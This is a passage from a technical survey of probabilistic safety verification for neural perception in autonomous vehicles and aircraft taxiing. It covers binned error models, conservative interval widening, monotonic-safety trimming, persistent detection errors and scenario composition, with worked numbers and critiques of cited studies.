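Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest proving that the missing errors cannot occur. That would justify the zeros, but would again require a specification of all possible camera images. Without such a proof, a time limit on the property still bounds how much the missing errors can add to the failure probability. Over 29 actions, the unobserved heading error can add at most $29 \times 0.0014$, or 0.041. Kueffner and colleagues explain that without a time limit, no finite sample can rule out an unseen transition, and in general no guarantee is possible.

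Error counts of zero matter more as the network improves. The two-step failure probability of about 0.00002 in the earlier retraining example assumes that TaxiNet never mistakes left for right or right for left. If both errors occur at the highest rates consistent with observing none in about 2,000 images each, the failure probability is 0.00026, roughly fifteen times higher.

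## Error rates that vary within a discrete state: emergency braking

More images narrow the confidence interval around a class's average error rate, but they do not show how far the error rate at the vehicle's current position differs from that average.

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle with a detector that reports only whether it sees the obstacle. Suppose the detector's success rate at a distance of $d$ metres is

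$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d-50)/10}},$$

an S-shaped *logistic curve* that rises from 27% at 60 metres to 50% at 50 metres and 73% at 40 metres. Between 40 and 45 metres, the detector succeeds 68% of the time on average, but only 62% of the time at the far edge. A model with five-metre bins uses 68% for the whole bin.

These differences need not average out over a run. Suppose the car takes a reading every five metres, at 60, 55, 50 and 45 metres, and collides if it misses the obstacle all four times. It is then at the far edge of a bin for every reading, and the collision probability is

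$$0.731 \times 0.622 \times 0.5 \times 0.378 = 0.086.$$

Multiplying the bin averages gives $0.678 \times 0.562 \times 0.438 \times 0.322 = 0.054$, which is too low by more than a third. This error would remain even with unlimited data. The 10-metre bands that Badithela and colleagues used for pedestrians have the same weakness.

### How grouping breaks the Markov property

Even if the car's first reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 55 and 60 metres, the collision probability is 0.0553, slightly above the 0.0537 that the bin averages give. A car that fails to detect the obstacle in one bin was probably towards the far side of it, so it will probably be towards the far side of the next bin too. The chance of another missed detection therefore depends on past readings as well as on the current bin, a dependence that a Markov chain over the bins leaves out.

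Grouping distances into bins also affects how the car moves in the model. If the car moves two metres between readings, it takes two or three readings in each five-metre bin. A Markov chain that records only the bin could give the car a 40% chance of leaving after each reading. This matches the average of 2.5 readings per bin, but it lets the car leave after one reading or stay for ten. If the detector misses 30% of the time, the chance of missing every reading in a bin is 0.09 for a real car that takes two readings there and 0.027 for one that takes three, but 0.146 in the chain.

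The chain overestimates the risk here, but it can also underestimate it. Suppose the danger is a false alarm, and the detector gives one in 10% of readings. Averaged over bins with two and three readings, the real car has a 23.1% chance of at least one false alarm per bin, while the chain gives 21.7%.

Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, describe the usual way to handle the car's motion. They divide distance and speed into a grid of boxes and compute where the car could be one step after starting anywhere in a given box, which gives a polygon that usually overlaps several boxes. The model allows a transition to each of them and leaves the choice to the scheduler, so it includes everything the real car can do.

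It also includes things the real car cannot do. In the two-metre example, a car in any bin might be close enough to the near edge to leave on its next step, so the scheduler can move it to a new bin after every reading, as if it covered five metres each time. The modelled car then gets one reading per bin, and its chance of missing the obstacle in that bin is 0.3.

### Widening each interval with a fitted curve

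In their 2025 paper on conservative perception models, Cleaveland and colleagues correct the detection rates, which a worst-case treatment of the motion does not do. They first divide the states into bins and compute a confidence interval $[\ell_i, u_i]$ for the average detection rate in each bin $i$, splitting a total allowed error of $\alpha$ among the bins.

They then fit a logistic curve to the detector's readings and measure how much it varies within each bin. If the curve's highest and lowest values in bin $i$ differ by $r_i$, the widened interval is

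$$[\,\ell_i - r_i,\;\; u_i + r_i\,],$$

cut off at 0 and 1. These intervals go into an interval MDP, together with the worst-case model of the controller and the car's motion.

In the example above, suppose the engineers have 500 readings between 40 and 45 metres and the detector succeeds in 68% of them. If four bins share an allowed error of 5%, the usual approximate margin gives an interval from 0.63 to 0.73. The curve varies by 0.11 within the bin, so widening the interval by that much on each side gives about 0.52 to 0.84.

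This is much wider than the true range of 0.62 to 0.73. The full variation is added at both ends because the average depends on where in the bin the readings come from. If they all came from the near edge, the average would equal the highest rate in the bin, and the rate at the far edge would be lower by the full 0.11. Engineers who knew that their readings were evenly spread could add only about half as much here.

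The widened intervals also account for the car's hidden position within the bin. The car's chance of detecting the obstacle lies inside the interval wherever it is in the bin and whatever its past readings suggest about that position. The bound therefore holds even for a car that is always at the far edge.

### The theorem and its main assumption

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that if the model of the controller and the motion is conservative, the model of the whole loop is also conservative with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the random draw of the data. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, describes this as a guarantee with a user-specified probability.

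The theorem assumes that within each bin, the fitted curve varies at least as much as the true detection rate. If the curve varies less, the widened interval may not contain the true rate at some positions, and the $1-\alpha$ level does not account for this possibility.

A fitted logistic curve can easily understate how much the detector's success rate varies within a bin, because the curve only rises or only falls and is nearly flat at both ends. In the example, the fitted rate changes by 0.007 between 5 and 10 metres. If the obstacle fills so much of the image at close range that the real detector's success rate drops from 98% to 80% somewhere in that bin, the true variation is about 25 times larger than the fitted one. The curve would also understate a sudden drop in the middle of the range, because it would spread the drop over several bins.

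Engineers can check for such failures by splitting a bin and comparing the detection rates in its parts. This may reveal a dip that the curve missed, but it cannot rule out a narrower one. The assumption is still weaker than assuming a constant rate within a bin, and it is clear enough for a reviewer to question.

### What the proof needs from successive readings

Cleaveland and colleagues model noise as a term $v(t)$, which affects what the sensor observes at time $t$. They require only that $v(t)$ belong to a set of possible values, which is not enough for their proof. The proof compares the interval model with an MDP of the true perception, in which the chance of detection depends only on the current state. Detection has this property if the noise at each time step is independent of the past and always has the same distribution.

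The bound would also hold if the chance of detection at the next reading, given everything that has happened so far, stayed within the interval. This somewhat weaker condition allows the noise to be mildly correlated over time.

This can fail when the success rate depends on fog. Suppose a detector succeeds 90% of the time on clear days and 40% of the time in fog, and one day in five is foggy. Its average success rate is 80%. With an interval from 0.75 to 0.85 for that rate, the model's upper bound on the probability of three misses in a row is $0.25^3$, or 0.016. The real probability is $0.8 \times 0.1^3 + 0.2 \times 0.6^3$, or 0.044. More data would make the error worse, because the interval would narrow around 0.80 and the bound would fall towards 0.008.

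Cleaveland and colleagues addressed part of this problem in their 2021 study. They observed that consecutive detections are correlated, because the weather and the car's position change little between images, so they made the chance of detection depend on the distance and the last three readings. Three yes-or-no readings have eight possible histories, so 20 distance bins of 10 metres require 160 detection rates. Their 180,500 readings provide about 1,100 per rate on average, but some histories are much rarer than others. Three readings also cannot fully identify a foggy day. In the 2025 theorem, perception does not depend on earlier readings, and the controller is stateless.

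### Two tests with a braking car

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on automatic emergency braking, once with a synthetic detector and once with YOLO11, a neural object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. The synthetic detector produces readings without a camera or neural network, and the researchers define its behavior, so they can compare the model with that known behavior. The YOLO11 test is harder because nobody knows the real detection curve or whether the noise meets the theorem's conditions.

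The error model for YOLO11 was estimated from about 181,000 readings, collected in 500 runs at constant speed. The braking system then controlled the car in another 500 runs, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The measured safety probability is therefore 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.38.

They compared the full method with two simpler versions. One used the observed detection rate in each bin as if it were exact, and its computed range never contained the measured safety probability. The other used confidence intervals but did not widen them with the curve, and it worked only for small bins. The full method was conservative in both experiments.

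The braking study offers stronger evidence than the taxiing study because it compares the model with closed-loop runs of the same network. Intervals alone were enough when the bins were narrow, which fits the explanation that the simpler versions fall short because they leave out variation within the bins.

But the test is lenient, because any lower bound between 0 and 0.34 counts as conservative for a system this unsafe. A braking system fit for the road would crash so rarely that 500 runs might not produce any failures, and the experiment gives little evidence of how useful the bound would be for such a system.

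The readings are also unlikely to be independent, because each run contributed about 362 of them. In the 2021 data, which had almost the same number of readings per run, the car started 200 metres away and took a reading roughly every 55 centimetres, so a five-metre bin contains about nine readings from each run. If those nine always agreed, the bin's margin of error would need to be three times as wide. The detector may also perform differently in braking runs than in the constant-speed runs.

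### Choosing the width of a bin

Narrowing the bins reduces how much the detection rate varies within each one, but also leaves fewer readings per bin. The four-reading example shows how these two effects combine. The table assumes 100 independent readings per metre between 40 and 60 metres and an allowed error of 5% shared among the bins. It also assumes that the fitted curve matches the true one and that the observed rates equal the true bin averages. The true collision probability is 0.086.

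| Bin width | Observed rates only | Upper bound from intervals alone | Upper bound with widened intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.079 | 0.212 | 0.243 |
| 2.5 m | 0.068 | 0.127 | 0.186 |
| 5 m | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.184 |
| 10 m | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.327 |

The observed rates are too optimistic at every bin width. The intervals alone give a valid bound for narrow bins, but for five-metre bins that bound falls below the true probability. Cleaveland and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments.

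The widened intervals are valid at every bin width, but their best result is still more than twice the true probability. With unlimited data, one-metre bins would give 0.094 and 10-metre bins would give 0.270, because more data does not reduce the variation within a bin. An engineer who collects more readings should therefore also make the bins narrower.

The bound becomes more pessimistic with each reading, because the worst case assumes an unfavourable detection rate every time. The example has only four readings and fixes the car's position exactly. A full model would also let the scheduler choose how the car moves between boxes, which would loosen the bound further. It would have more states, especially with narrow bins, so the model checker would take longer.

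A loose bound can still show that a system meets its requirement. If the collision probability must be below 0.25, a bound of 0.184 is enough. If it must be below 0.1, the real system in this example meets the requirement, but the engineers could not show this with any of the widths in the table. They would need to collect more data or find a tighter method, and could not conclude from the bound that the system is unsafe.

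### Using the fact that some states are safer

A large part of the computation comes from the scheduler's many choices. The 2021 study reduces these choices using *monotonic safety*. Engineers often know that one state is safer than another. For example, a car is usually safer when it is farther from an obstacle or moving more slowly. If the car could move from its current box to either of two boxes, and one is known to be safer, the model can drop the safer box and keep the more dangerous one.

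Cleaveland and colleagues prove that this trimming leaves the lowest safety probability unchanged under two conditions. The supposedly safer state must have at least as high a safety probability as the other under every worst-case scheduler, and the model must have no infinite runs, which holds for a car that eventually stops or crashes. The proof takes a worst-case scheduler that picks the safer box and changes its choice to the other box. This change cannot raise the safety probability, so at least one worst-case scheduler remains after the trimming.

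The study's braking system used YOLOv3 and treated the obstacle as detected if at least two of the last three readings were positive. The controller then chose no braking, light braking or maximum braking based on the time to collision at the current speed and a warning index that compares the distance to the obstacle with the distance needed to stop.

Trimming made model checking about ten times faster for this system, and up to a hundred times faster for a second case study, in which a controller keeps water tanks from running dry or overflowing. For a car that started 160 metres away at 20 metres per second, the trimmed model also gave a higher probability of a crash than the simulator, where 20 of 300 runs ended in a crash.

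Trimming helps even more when engineers estimate the worst case by sampling schedulers at random, because most random schedulers are far from the worst case. For a start at 160 metres and 18 metres per second, the lowest safety probability among ten random schedulers was 0.966 in the original model and 0.802 in the trimmed one. Every scheduler of the trimmed model is also available in the original, so the original's true minimum is at most about 0.8, apart from sampling error, well below the 0.966 that the search found. Searching the original model also took longer, at 608 seconds compared with 228 for the trimmed one.

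### When farther or slower is not safer

The ordering can fail because the detector works better at close range. In one of the study's counterexamples, a car travels at 11 metres per second, takes one reading per second and slows by 10 metres per second whenever it detects the obstacle. The chance of detection falls by five percentage points for every metre of distance. A car that starts 13 metres away avoids a collision with probability 0.315, compared with 0.296 for a car that starts 14 metres away. The extra metre gives the farther car another chance to brake at the end, but the better first reading at 13 metres helps more. If the chance of detection fell half as fast with distance, the farther car would be safer.

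A controller with several braking levels can make a faster car safer. In another counterexample, the car brakes hard within 11 metres of the obstacle and lightly beyond that, and the detector succeeds half the time. From 20 metres away, a car at 9 metres per second reaches the hard-braking zone after one step and avoids a collision with probability 0.5. A car at 8 metres per second is still 12 metres away after one step, so it brakes lightly at best and avoids a collision with probability 0.344.

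Both failures occur near a boundary, where a small change in distance or speed changes the detection rate or the braking level. Dividing the detection curve into bins creates more such boundaries. A real detector may improve smoothly as the car approaches, but in the model its success rate jumps at the edge of each bin. The ordering can fail at these jumps even if it holds for the real car.

Cleaveland and colleagues measured how often the ordering holds in a small braking model, with a car 9 metres away at 1.2 metres per second. They checked all 11,664 schedulers for each of the 17 pairs of states involved in the trimming. The ordering held under every scheduler for 15 pairs, but under only 50% and 66% of schedulers for the other two.

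Two bad pairs were enough to make the result unsafe. Trimming raised the lowest safety probability from 0.986 to 0.990, so the computed collision probability fell from 1.4% to 1.0%. In a small water-tank model, trimming raised the lowest safety probability from 0.261 to 0.303. The study describes the trimmed models as "empirically conservative" because they did not overstate safety compared with the simulations. Pessimism elsewhere in the model may have happened to outweigh the error from trimming, and a tighter model would have less pessimism to offset that error.

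*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a related property, *monotone dynamics*, to certify the safety of systems whose equations are unknown. Dynamics are monotone if they preserve the order of any two ordered states, so testing a few extreme cases in a simulator is enough to answer safety questions. The braking car in the second counterexample does not have monotone dynamics. After two detections of the obstacle, a car that started at 9 metres per second has stopped, while one that started at 8 is still moving at 2.

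Engineers can still use trimming to compare many designs quickly, since it usually changes the results only a little. To calculate the figure for a safety case, they would need to either prove the ordering for every pair they trim or keep both options wherever a pair lies near a braking threshold or the edge of a detection bin.

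## Errors that persist over time and changing environments

An error model built from a single confusion matrix samples each error independently of earlier ones. If a detector misses obstacles in 10% of images, the model gives every new image a 10% chance of a miss, even when the detector has just missed the same obstacle twice. The matrix's counts don't depend on the order of the images, so they cannot show whether misses come in runs.

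The detectors in this table all miss 10% of images, so they all have the same confusion matrix.

| How the misses are related | Three misses in a row | Fourteen misses in a row | At least one miss in ten readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001 | 0.00000000000001 | 0.65 |
| A miss follows a miss 80% of the time | 0.064 | 0.0055 | 0.26 |
| One cause decides the whole run | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

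In the middle row, three consecutive misses have probability $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8$. A miss follows a successful detection 2.2% of the time, which keeps the overall miss rate at 10%.

The column for fourteen misses comes from a real design problem. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracking software loses a stopped vehicle ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Fourteen misses in a row would practically never happen if errors were independent, but they happen in about one in 180 stretches of fourteen readings if misses persist as in the middle row.

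The effect reverses in the last column, where a single error is enough to cause a failure. Persistent errors are then less dangerous than independent ones with the same average rate, because they are concentrated in fewer runs. Engineers therefore can't correct for persistence with a fixed safety margin. They need to know how long errors last and how many in a row the controller can tolerate.

### Evidence from driving data

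In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) call the independence assumption unrealistic for complex detectors that report at short intervals. In one of their examples, from the public KITTI driving recordings, a lidar (laser ranging) detector lost a distant car for three frames and then found it again. The likely causes were the car's distance and its black surfaces, which absorb laser light.

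When a detector misses a car in several consecutive frames, tracking software has to estimate whether the car is still there. Suppose the software assigned this a probability of 0.999 before the misses, and the detector misses a visible car in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, three in a row reduce the probability that the car exists to 0.11. If the misses are persistent, the probability falls only to 0.875 in an example where the effect of a miss halves with each frame. By Bayes' rule, this corresponds to a probability of about 0.007 that the detector misses a visible car three times in a row, compared with 0.000125 for independent misses.

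Motro and Ghosh added a hidden yes-or-no property, "detectable", to each tracked object and let it change over time as a Markov chain. This raised a standard tracking score from 73.4 to 74.7 for a simple lidar detector, and from 45.7 to 46.5 for a camera combined with sparse lidar. It made almost no difference for their strongest detector (86.4 and 86.6). They suggest that this detector rarely missed a car unexpectedly, since the tracker already accounted for cars hidden behind other objects. If they are right, some of the persistence in detection errors disappears once a model includes visible causes such as these hidden cars.

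*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik et al., 2020) examines how persistent detection errors affect a whole driving system. In simulation, a car followed another vehicle that was hidden from the driving software at random. A two-state Markov chain determined when the vehicle was visible, which let the researchers vary the overall detection rate and the typical length of a detection gap separately. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

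Frequent short interruptions did more harm in another of their tests, where a pedestrian crossed the road. The software detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes mistook the pedestrian for a new object and had to start estimating the walking speed again. When this happened in nearly half of all frames, the software could not predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake.

Some detectors also make errors that last for only one frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects that a detector finds in one frame, misses in the next and finds again in the one after. A model that treats errors as independent between frames would overstate the risk of long gaps from errors of this type.

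Weather can change how errors cluster as well as how often they occur. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for automated driving, therefore relates single-frame errors to dangerous sequences with a formula that may differ between conditions. In one of its examples, a car waiting to turn left repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, and so gets that vehicle's speed wrong. Rain could cause such a series of errors.

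These studies give good reasons to expect errors to persist, but neither Motro and Ghosh nor Piazzoni and colleagues report how often one miss follows another in recorded data. The 80% in the table above is only an illustration, and engineers would have to measure the real value for their own detector.

### Adding memory to the error model

A Markov chain can represent persistent errors, with no changes to the model checker, if its state includes the previous reading. A car 40 metres from an obstacle is then in one state if it has just detected the obstacle and another if it has just missed it, and each state has its own row in the error table.

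Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, estimated a model of this kind by running the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the 1,000 recorded scenes of nuScenes. For each condition $c$, they counted how often an object went from state $k$ to state $l$ between consecutive labelled frames, where 1 means detected and 0 means missed. The estimated transition probability is

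$$\hat a^{\,c}_{kl} = \frac{w^c_{kl}}{w^c_{k0} + w^c_{k1}},$$

where $w^c_{kl}$ is the count. This is the confusion-matrix formula applied to pairs of frames, so the data must consist of labelled sequences in which the same object can be followed from frame to frame. A collection of separate photographs is no use for this, however large it is.

The conditions combine four levels of visibility with a grid around the car, whose cells are 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide. This makes 480 conditions out to 100 metres, many with little data. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore smoothed the estimates, so that a cell with few observations takes a value close to the average of its neighbours. This is sensible for simulation, but it produces single estimates without confidence intervals and assigns unmeasured values to cells without data.

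The average length of a detection gap also depends on the interval between frames. If a miss follows a miss 80% of the time at nuScenes's two labelled frames per second, the average gap lasts 2.5 seconds. Using the same 80% in a model with ten readings per second would shorten the average gap to half a second.

In the model by Piazzoni and colleagues, missed detections depend on earlier frames, but position errors are independent from frame to frame. When a pedestrian stepped in front of the simulated car, the camera-only version came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs. The versions with lidar never came that close, although their detection rates were similar. Piazzoni and colleagues attribute the camera-only result to the camera's large position errors. But a position error that changes at random in every frame makes a pedestrian seem to jump around, which spoils any estimate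 of speed, whereas a constant offset would not. The assumption of independent errors may therefore have made the camera look worse than it is.

For TaxiNet, the memory would have to contain the previous report, which can take 15 values. Combined with the 15 true states, this gives 225 rows of 15 probabilities each. Boeing's 11,108 images would provide an average of 49 per row, but only if they came from continuous recordings.

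### Causes that last longer than the memory

A model that conditions only on the previous reading is not enough when the cause of the errors lasts for the whole run. The foggy-day detector from the braking example misses far more readings in fog than on clear days. Overall, it misses 20% of readings, and after a miss it misses the next reading 40% of the time. A model built from these two rates gives the correct probabilities for any two consecutive readings, but it increasingly underestimates the probability of longer sequences of misses.

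| Misses in a row | Real probability | Model that remembers one reading | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.00005 | 0.0000001 |

The model forgets the fog as soon as the detector succeeds once.

Adding fog to the model's state works better than lengthening its memory. The model then has one error table for clear days, another for foggy days, and a probability for each kind of day. Its results for the detector above are exact. If fog can start or clear during a run, the model also needs the probabilities of these changes.

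To estimate such a model, engineers need images sorted by condition and a record of how often each condition occurs. They also need images from many separate occasions of each condition, because ten thousand images from three foggy mornings can describe those mornings precisely but provide little information about fog in general.

### A separate error table for each lighting condition

Watson and colleagues applied this idea to TaxiNet by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark sets. TaxiNet's heading accuracy is 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. If these are the images from the 2023 study, where overall heading accuracy was 69.99%, about 43% of them are bright.

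The type of error changes too. These counts are for an aircraft on the centre line that TaxiNet also places on the centre line.

| Lighting | True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Straight | 964 | 44 | 30 |
| Dark | Straight | 499 | 621 | 14 |
| Bright | Right | 3 | 1 | 258 |
| Dark | Right | 188 | 23 | 84 |

In dark images, TaxiNet classifies straight headings as left more often than as straight. Its errors on right headings, which caused most of the early failures in the original taxiing model, also occur almost entirely in dark images. The camera's mounting, which Păsăreanu and colleagues suggested as a cause, cannot be the only one, because TaxiNet classifies 98% of right headings correctly in bright light.

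### Joining scenarios together

A *scenario* in this method is a pair $(e, H)$, an environment condition $e$ that lasts for $H$ steps. If $P_e$ is the transition table for that condition, with the error state in the last row and column, then multiplying it by itself $H$ times gives

$$P_e^H = \begin{bmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The vector $b$ contains the probability of failing during the scenario from each starting state, as before. The matrix $A$ contains the probability of ending the scenario in each of the other states. The pair $(A, b)$ is the scenario's *summary*. Analyzing the next scenario requires only this summary, since it doesn't matter how the vehicle reached its current state.

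Two scenarios in sequence have the summary

$$(A_1 A_2,\;\; b_1 + A_1 b_2).$$

The vehicle fails in the first scenario with probability $b_1$, or survives it, ends up in some state and fails from there in the second. Watson and colleagues illustrate summaries with an example that has two safe states:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

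If the scenario happens twice, the failure probability is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34$ from the first state and 0.21 from the second.

An engineer may know only roughly where the vehicle starts. Watson and colleagues express such knowledge as linear limits on the starting distribution $x$ and find the worst distribution within them by solving

$$\max_x\; x \cdot b \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \cdot a_i \le \theta_i, \quad x \ge 0, \quad \textstyle\sum_s x(s) = 1.$$

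Here each vector $a_i$ marks a group of states and $\theta_i$ is the highest total probability the group may have. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

For taxiing, a "nominal" start means that the aircraft is centred and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90%. The linear program puts the other 10% in the most dangerous state. For two bright scenarios of 20 steps each, this is the far-right strip with the aircraft pointing right, where the failure probability is 0.221. From a centred start it is only 0.009, so the worst case is

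$$0.9 \times 0.009 + 0.1 \times 0.221 = 0.030.$$

Nearly three quarters of the result comes from the allowance for a bad start.

### Bright, dark and pooled results

The table gives the worst-case failure probabilities for two 20-step scenarios. In the last column, the aircraft starts in one of the three middle strips with at least 90% probability, and its heading can take any value within the limits.

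| Lighting | Nominal start | Start in the middle strips |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 |

The pooled model uses a single error table for all images, as the 2023 study did. This is equivalent to choosing bright or dark lighting at random at each step. Its figure of 0.307 is ten times the correct value for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and just over half the correct value for one that taxis in the dark.

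The pooled figure is more accurate as an average over many flights. If 43% of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the average would be about 0.33. A company operating in that mix of lighting could use the pooled figure to estimate its total number of failures, but not to decide whether to taxi after sunset. The figure would also be wrong for an airport with a different mix, because the 43% depends on when Boeing took its photographs.

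The result is also worse when the dark scenario comes before the bright one, mostly because of the 10% allowance for a bad start. An aircraft that starts at the far right and points right usually recovers in bright light, but in the dark it fails within 20 steps with probability 0.829.

(Watson and colleagues also give results for a start at the far right, but these do not fit the rest of the paper. Their figure for dark followed by bright is 0.455, although this 0.829 is for the dark scenario alone. The printed results match a start at the far left.)

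The pooled result is also well below the 0.467 calculated earlier for 29 actions, even though the run is longer and the start is less favourable. One likely reason is that the new tables count each combination of position and heading directly, whereas the 2023 model multiplied two separate error rates. If so, assuming that position and heading errors are independent made the original system look considerably worse. Watson and colleagues adapted the earlier PRISM model, so any changes they made to its motion rules could also have contributed.

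Computing the summaries for taxiing took 80 seconds, and joining them then took almost no time. PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse a sequence of 64 bright scenarios as one large model.

### A model race car

The paper's other case study is a simulated car based on F1Tenth, a competition for small autonomous race cars. The car uses 21 lidar distances instead of a camera. The conditions are the types of track segment (left turn, right turn or straight), and the car has 30 steps to complete each one. It fails if it hits a wall or runs out of time.

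From a nominal start, four right turns have a failure probability of at most 0.069, compared with 0.338 for four left turns. A right turn followed by two straights and a left turn has a higher failure probability than either, 0.514, although it contains only one left turn. The earlier segments presumably leave the car badly placed for that turn. Calculating each segment's failure probability from a nominal start and then combining them would miss this effect. The matrix $A$ includes it because it carries the car's position from one segment to the next.

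Watson and colleagues also derive a failure probability of exactly zero for any number of consecutive straight segments. This is true of the model, but with 1,000 simulated observations per state and segment type, an error that never appeared could still have a rate of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### When nobody knows the sequence in advance

No one can predict how often the light will change while an aircraft taxis, so Watson and colleagues derive a bound that holds for any order of the listed scenarios.

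The engineer needs a condition $\phi$ on the distribution over states, and a number $\epsilon$, with two properties. From any distribution that satisfies $\phi$, each scenario must fail with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. The vehicles that survive the scenario must again have a distribution that satisfies $\phi$. Survivors then face at most the same risk in the next scenario, whichever one it is. They get through each scenario with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, and through $k$ scenarios with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^k$. The failure probability is therefore at most

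$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^k.$$

This does not assume that failures in different scenarios are independent, because $\epsilon$ limits the risk for vehicles that have survived everything so far.

In the two-state example, $\phi$ says that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The failure probability is $0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, which is highest at $x = (0.7, 0.3)$:

$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.17.$$

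The survivors satisfy $\phi$ again, so the rule applies with $\epsilon = 0.17$. Watson and colleagues give 0.15 and say that Z3, an automated solver, can confirm it, but 0.15 is too low for this starting distribution. The mistake appears in both the preprint and the authors' copy of the conference paper, and affects the bound but not the rule. Over five scenarios, the real failure probability from this start is 0.568. The rule gives a bound of 0.606 with the correct value of $\epsilon$ and 0.556 with the printed one, which is below the real probability.

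To find a suitable $\phi$ for a real system, Watson and colleagues pick a value of $\epsilon$ and let $\phi$ contain every distribution from which each scenario fails with probability at most $\epsilon$. Z3 then checks whether the survivors still satisfy $\phi$. If not, the engineer tries a higher $\epsilon$. This worked with $\epsilon = 0.306$ for bright and dark taxiing in any order.

The bound for two scenarios is then $1 - 0.694^2 = 0.518$. This is lower than the 0.551 for two dark scenarios in the table above, but the two do not conflict because the rule requires a better start than the nominal one, one in which the most dangerous state has a probability of at most about 1%.

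Watson and colleagues call the bound "not tight" and plot it against the real worst case without giving numbers. Their other results allow a rough check for an aircraft that starts centred and pointing straight. With two dark scenarios, its failure probability works out at 0.50 to 0.52, so the bound of 0.518 is almost exact. With two bright scenarios, the probability is 0.009, so the same bound is more than fifty times too high. The bound has to cover darkness every time, so it is accurate only if the aircraft meets the worst conditions.

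After ten scenarios the bound reaches 0.97, which is too high to help in deciding whether to operate. For bright scenarios alone, $\epsilon = 0.01$ works, and the bound after ten scenarios is 0.096. For the race car on an unknown track, the lowest $\epsilon$ that worked was 0.74, or 0.13 if the track has no left turns. A developer could lower these values far more by restricting where the vehicle operates than by refining the calculation.

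### Conditions missing from the list

The bound covers the listed scenarios in any order, but it does not cover conditions outside the list. Snow, for example, may cause errors that occur in neither the bright nor the dark images, and the failure probability in snow could then exceed $\epsilon$.

Conditions between the listed ones are easier to handle. If TaxiNet's error rates at dusk are a weighted average of its bright and dark rates, an engineer can build a Markov decision process in which the scheduler chooses the bright or the dark table at every step. The worst case of this model covers every such average, as well as changes in conditions during a scenario, which the 20-step scenarios exclude. The assumption may not hold, because long shadows and a low sun could cause errors that are rare in both bright and dark conditions, and only images taken at dusk would show this. Watson and colleagues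 leave gradual changes in the environment to future work.

Conditions also vary within each category. The dark images may include both floodlit and unlit taxiways, and the dark table averages over the two just as the pooled table averages over bright and dark. Within a scenario, the model still draws each error without reference to earlier ones. It therefore accounts for errors that persist because of darkness, but not for those that persist because of something like a skid mark beside the painted line, which could cause TaxiNet to make errors for several steps in a row.

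Engineers can at least put an upper bound on how often unlisted conditions occur. If one run in a hundred meets such a condition and nothing is known about how the system behaves in it, a cautious analysis must count all those runs as failures. This would raise the result for two bright scenarios from 0.030 to 0.040. To claim with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of runs meet an unlisted condition, engineers would need about 300 independent runs in which every condition was on the list. They would also need a reliable way to recognise an unfamiliar condition.

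## Checking the error model in a new environment

Every failure probability so far assumes that the labelled images are representative of those the vehicle will meet. For an error model, this means that the images of each state are independent draws, that every state the vehicle can reach has enough of them, and that the network makes errors at the same rates in operation as on the labelled images. If $\alpha'$ is the error model for the place of operation, the last condition is

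$$\alpha'(s, \hat s) = \alpha(s, \hat s) \quad \text{for every reachable } s \text{ and every } \hat s.$$

Images from the new environment may differ from the original ones, but the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to how much the error rates will change. A fresh coat of paint on the centre line could change the error rates a lot, while a new hangar in the background changes thousands more pixels and does no harm if it doesn't affect TaxiNet's output.

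### How data stop being representative

Watson and colleagues use separate tables for bright and dark images, which assumes that the lighting condition and the discrete state together determine the distribution of the network's outputs. This assumption can fail at a second airport with the same light but different tarmac.

Simulated images are another common source of mismatch. A simulator provides the true state directly and can place an aircraft at the edge of the taxiway without risk, but a network may respond differently to real images. Katz and colleagues steered their simulated aircraft from nine starting positions, once with generated images and once with what they call true images, and the paths looked similar. The generator's training images came from the X-Plane flight simulator, as Akinwande and colleagues note, so the comparison does not involve a real camera. *Verification of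 Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) acknowledges that its proofs would need further guarantees to apply outside simulation.

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) bounds the difference between simulated and real behaviour with at least a stated probability. But it compares how the two systems move, not what their cameras record. To check an error model, engineers would have to compare the simulated and real error tables row by row, which requires some of the labelled photographs that the simulator was meant to replace.

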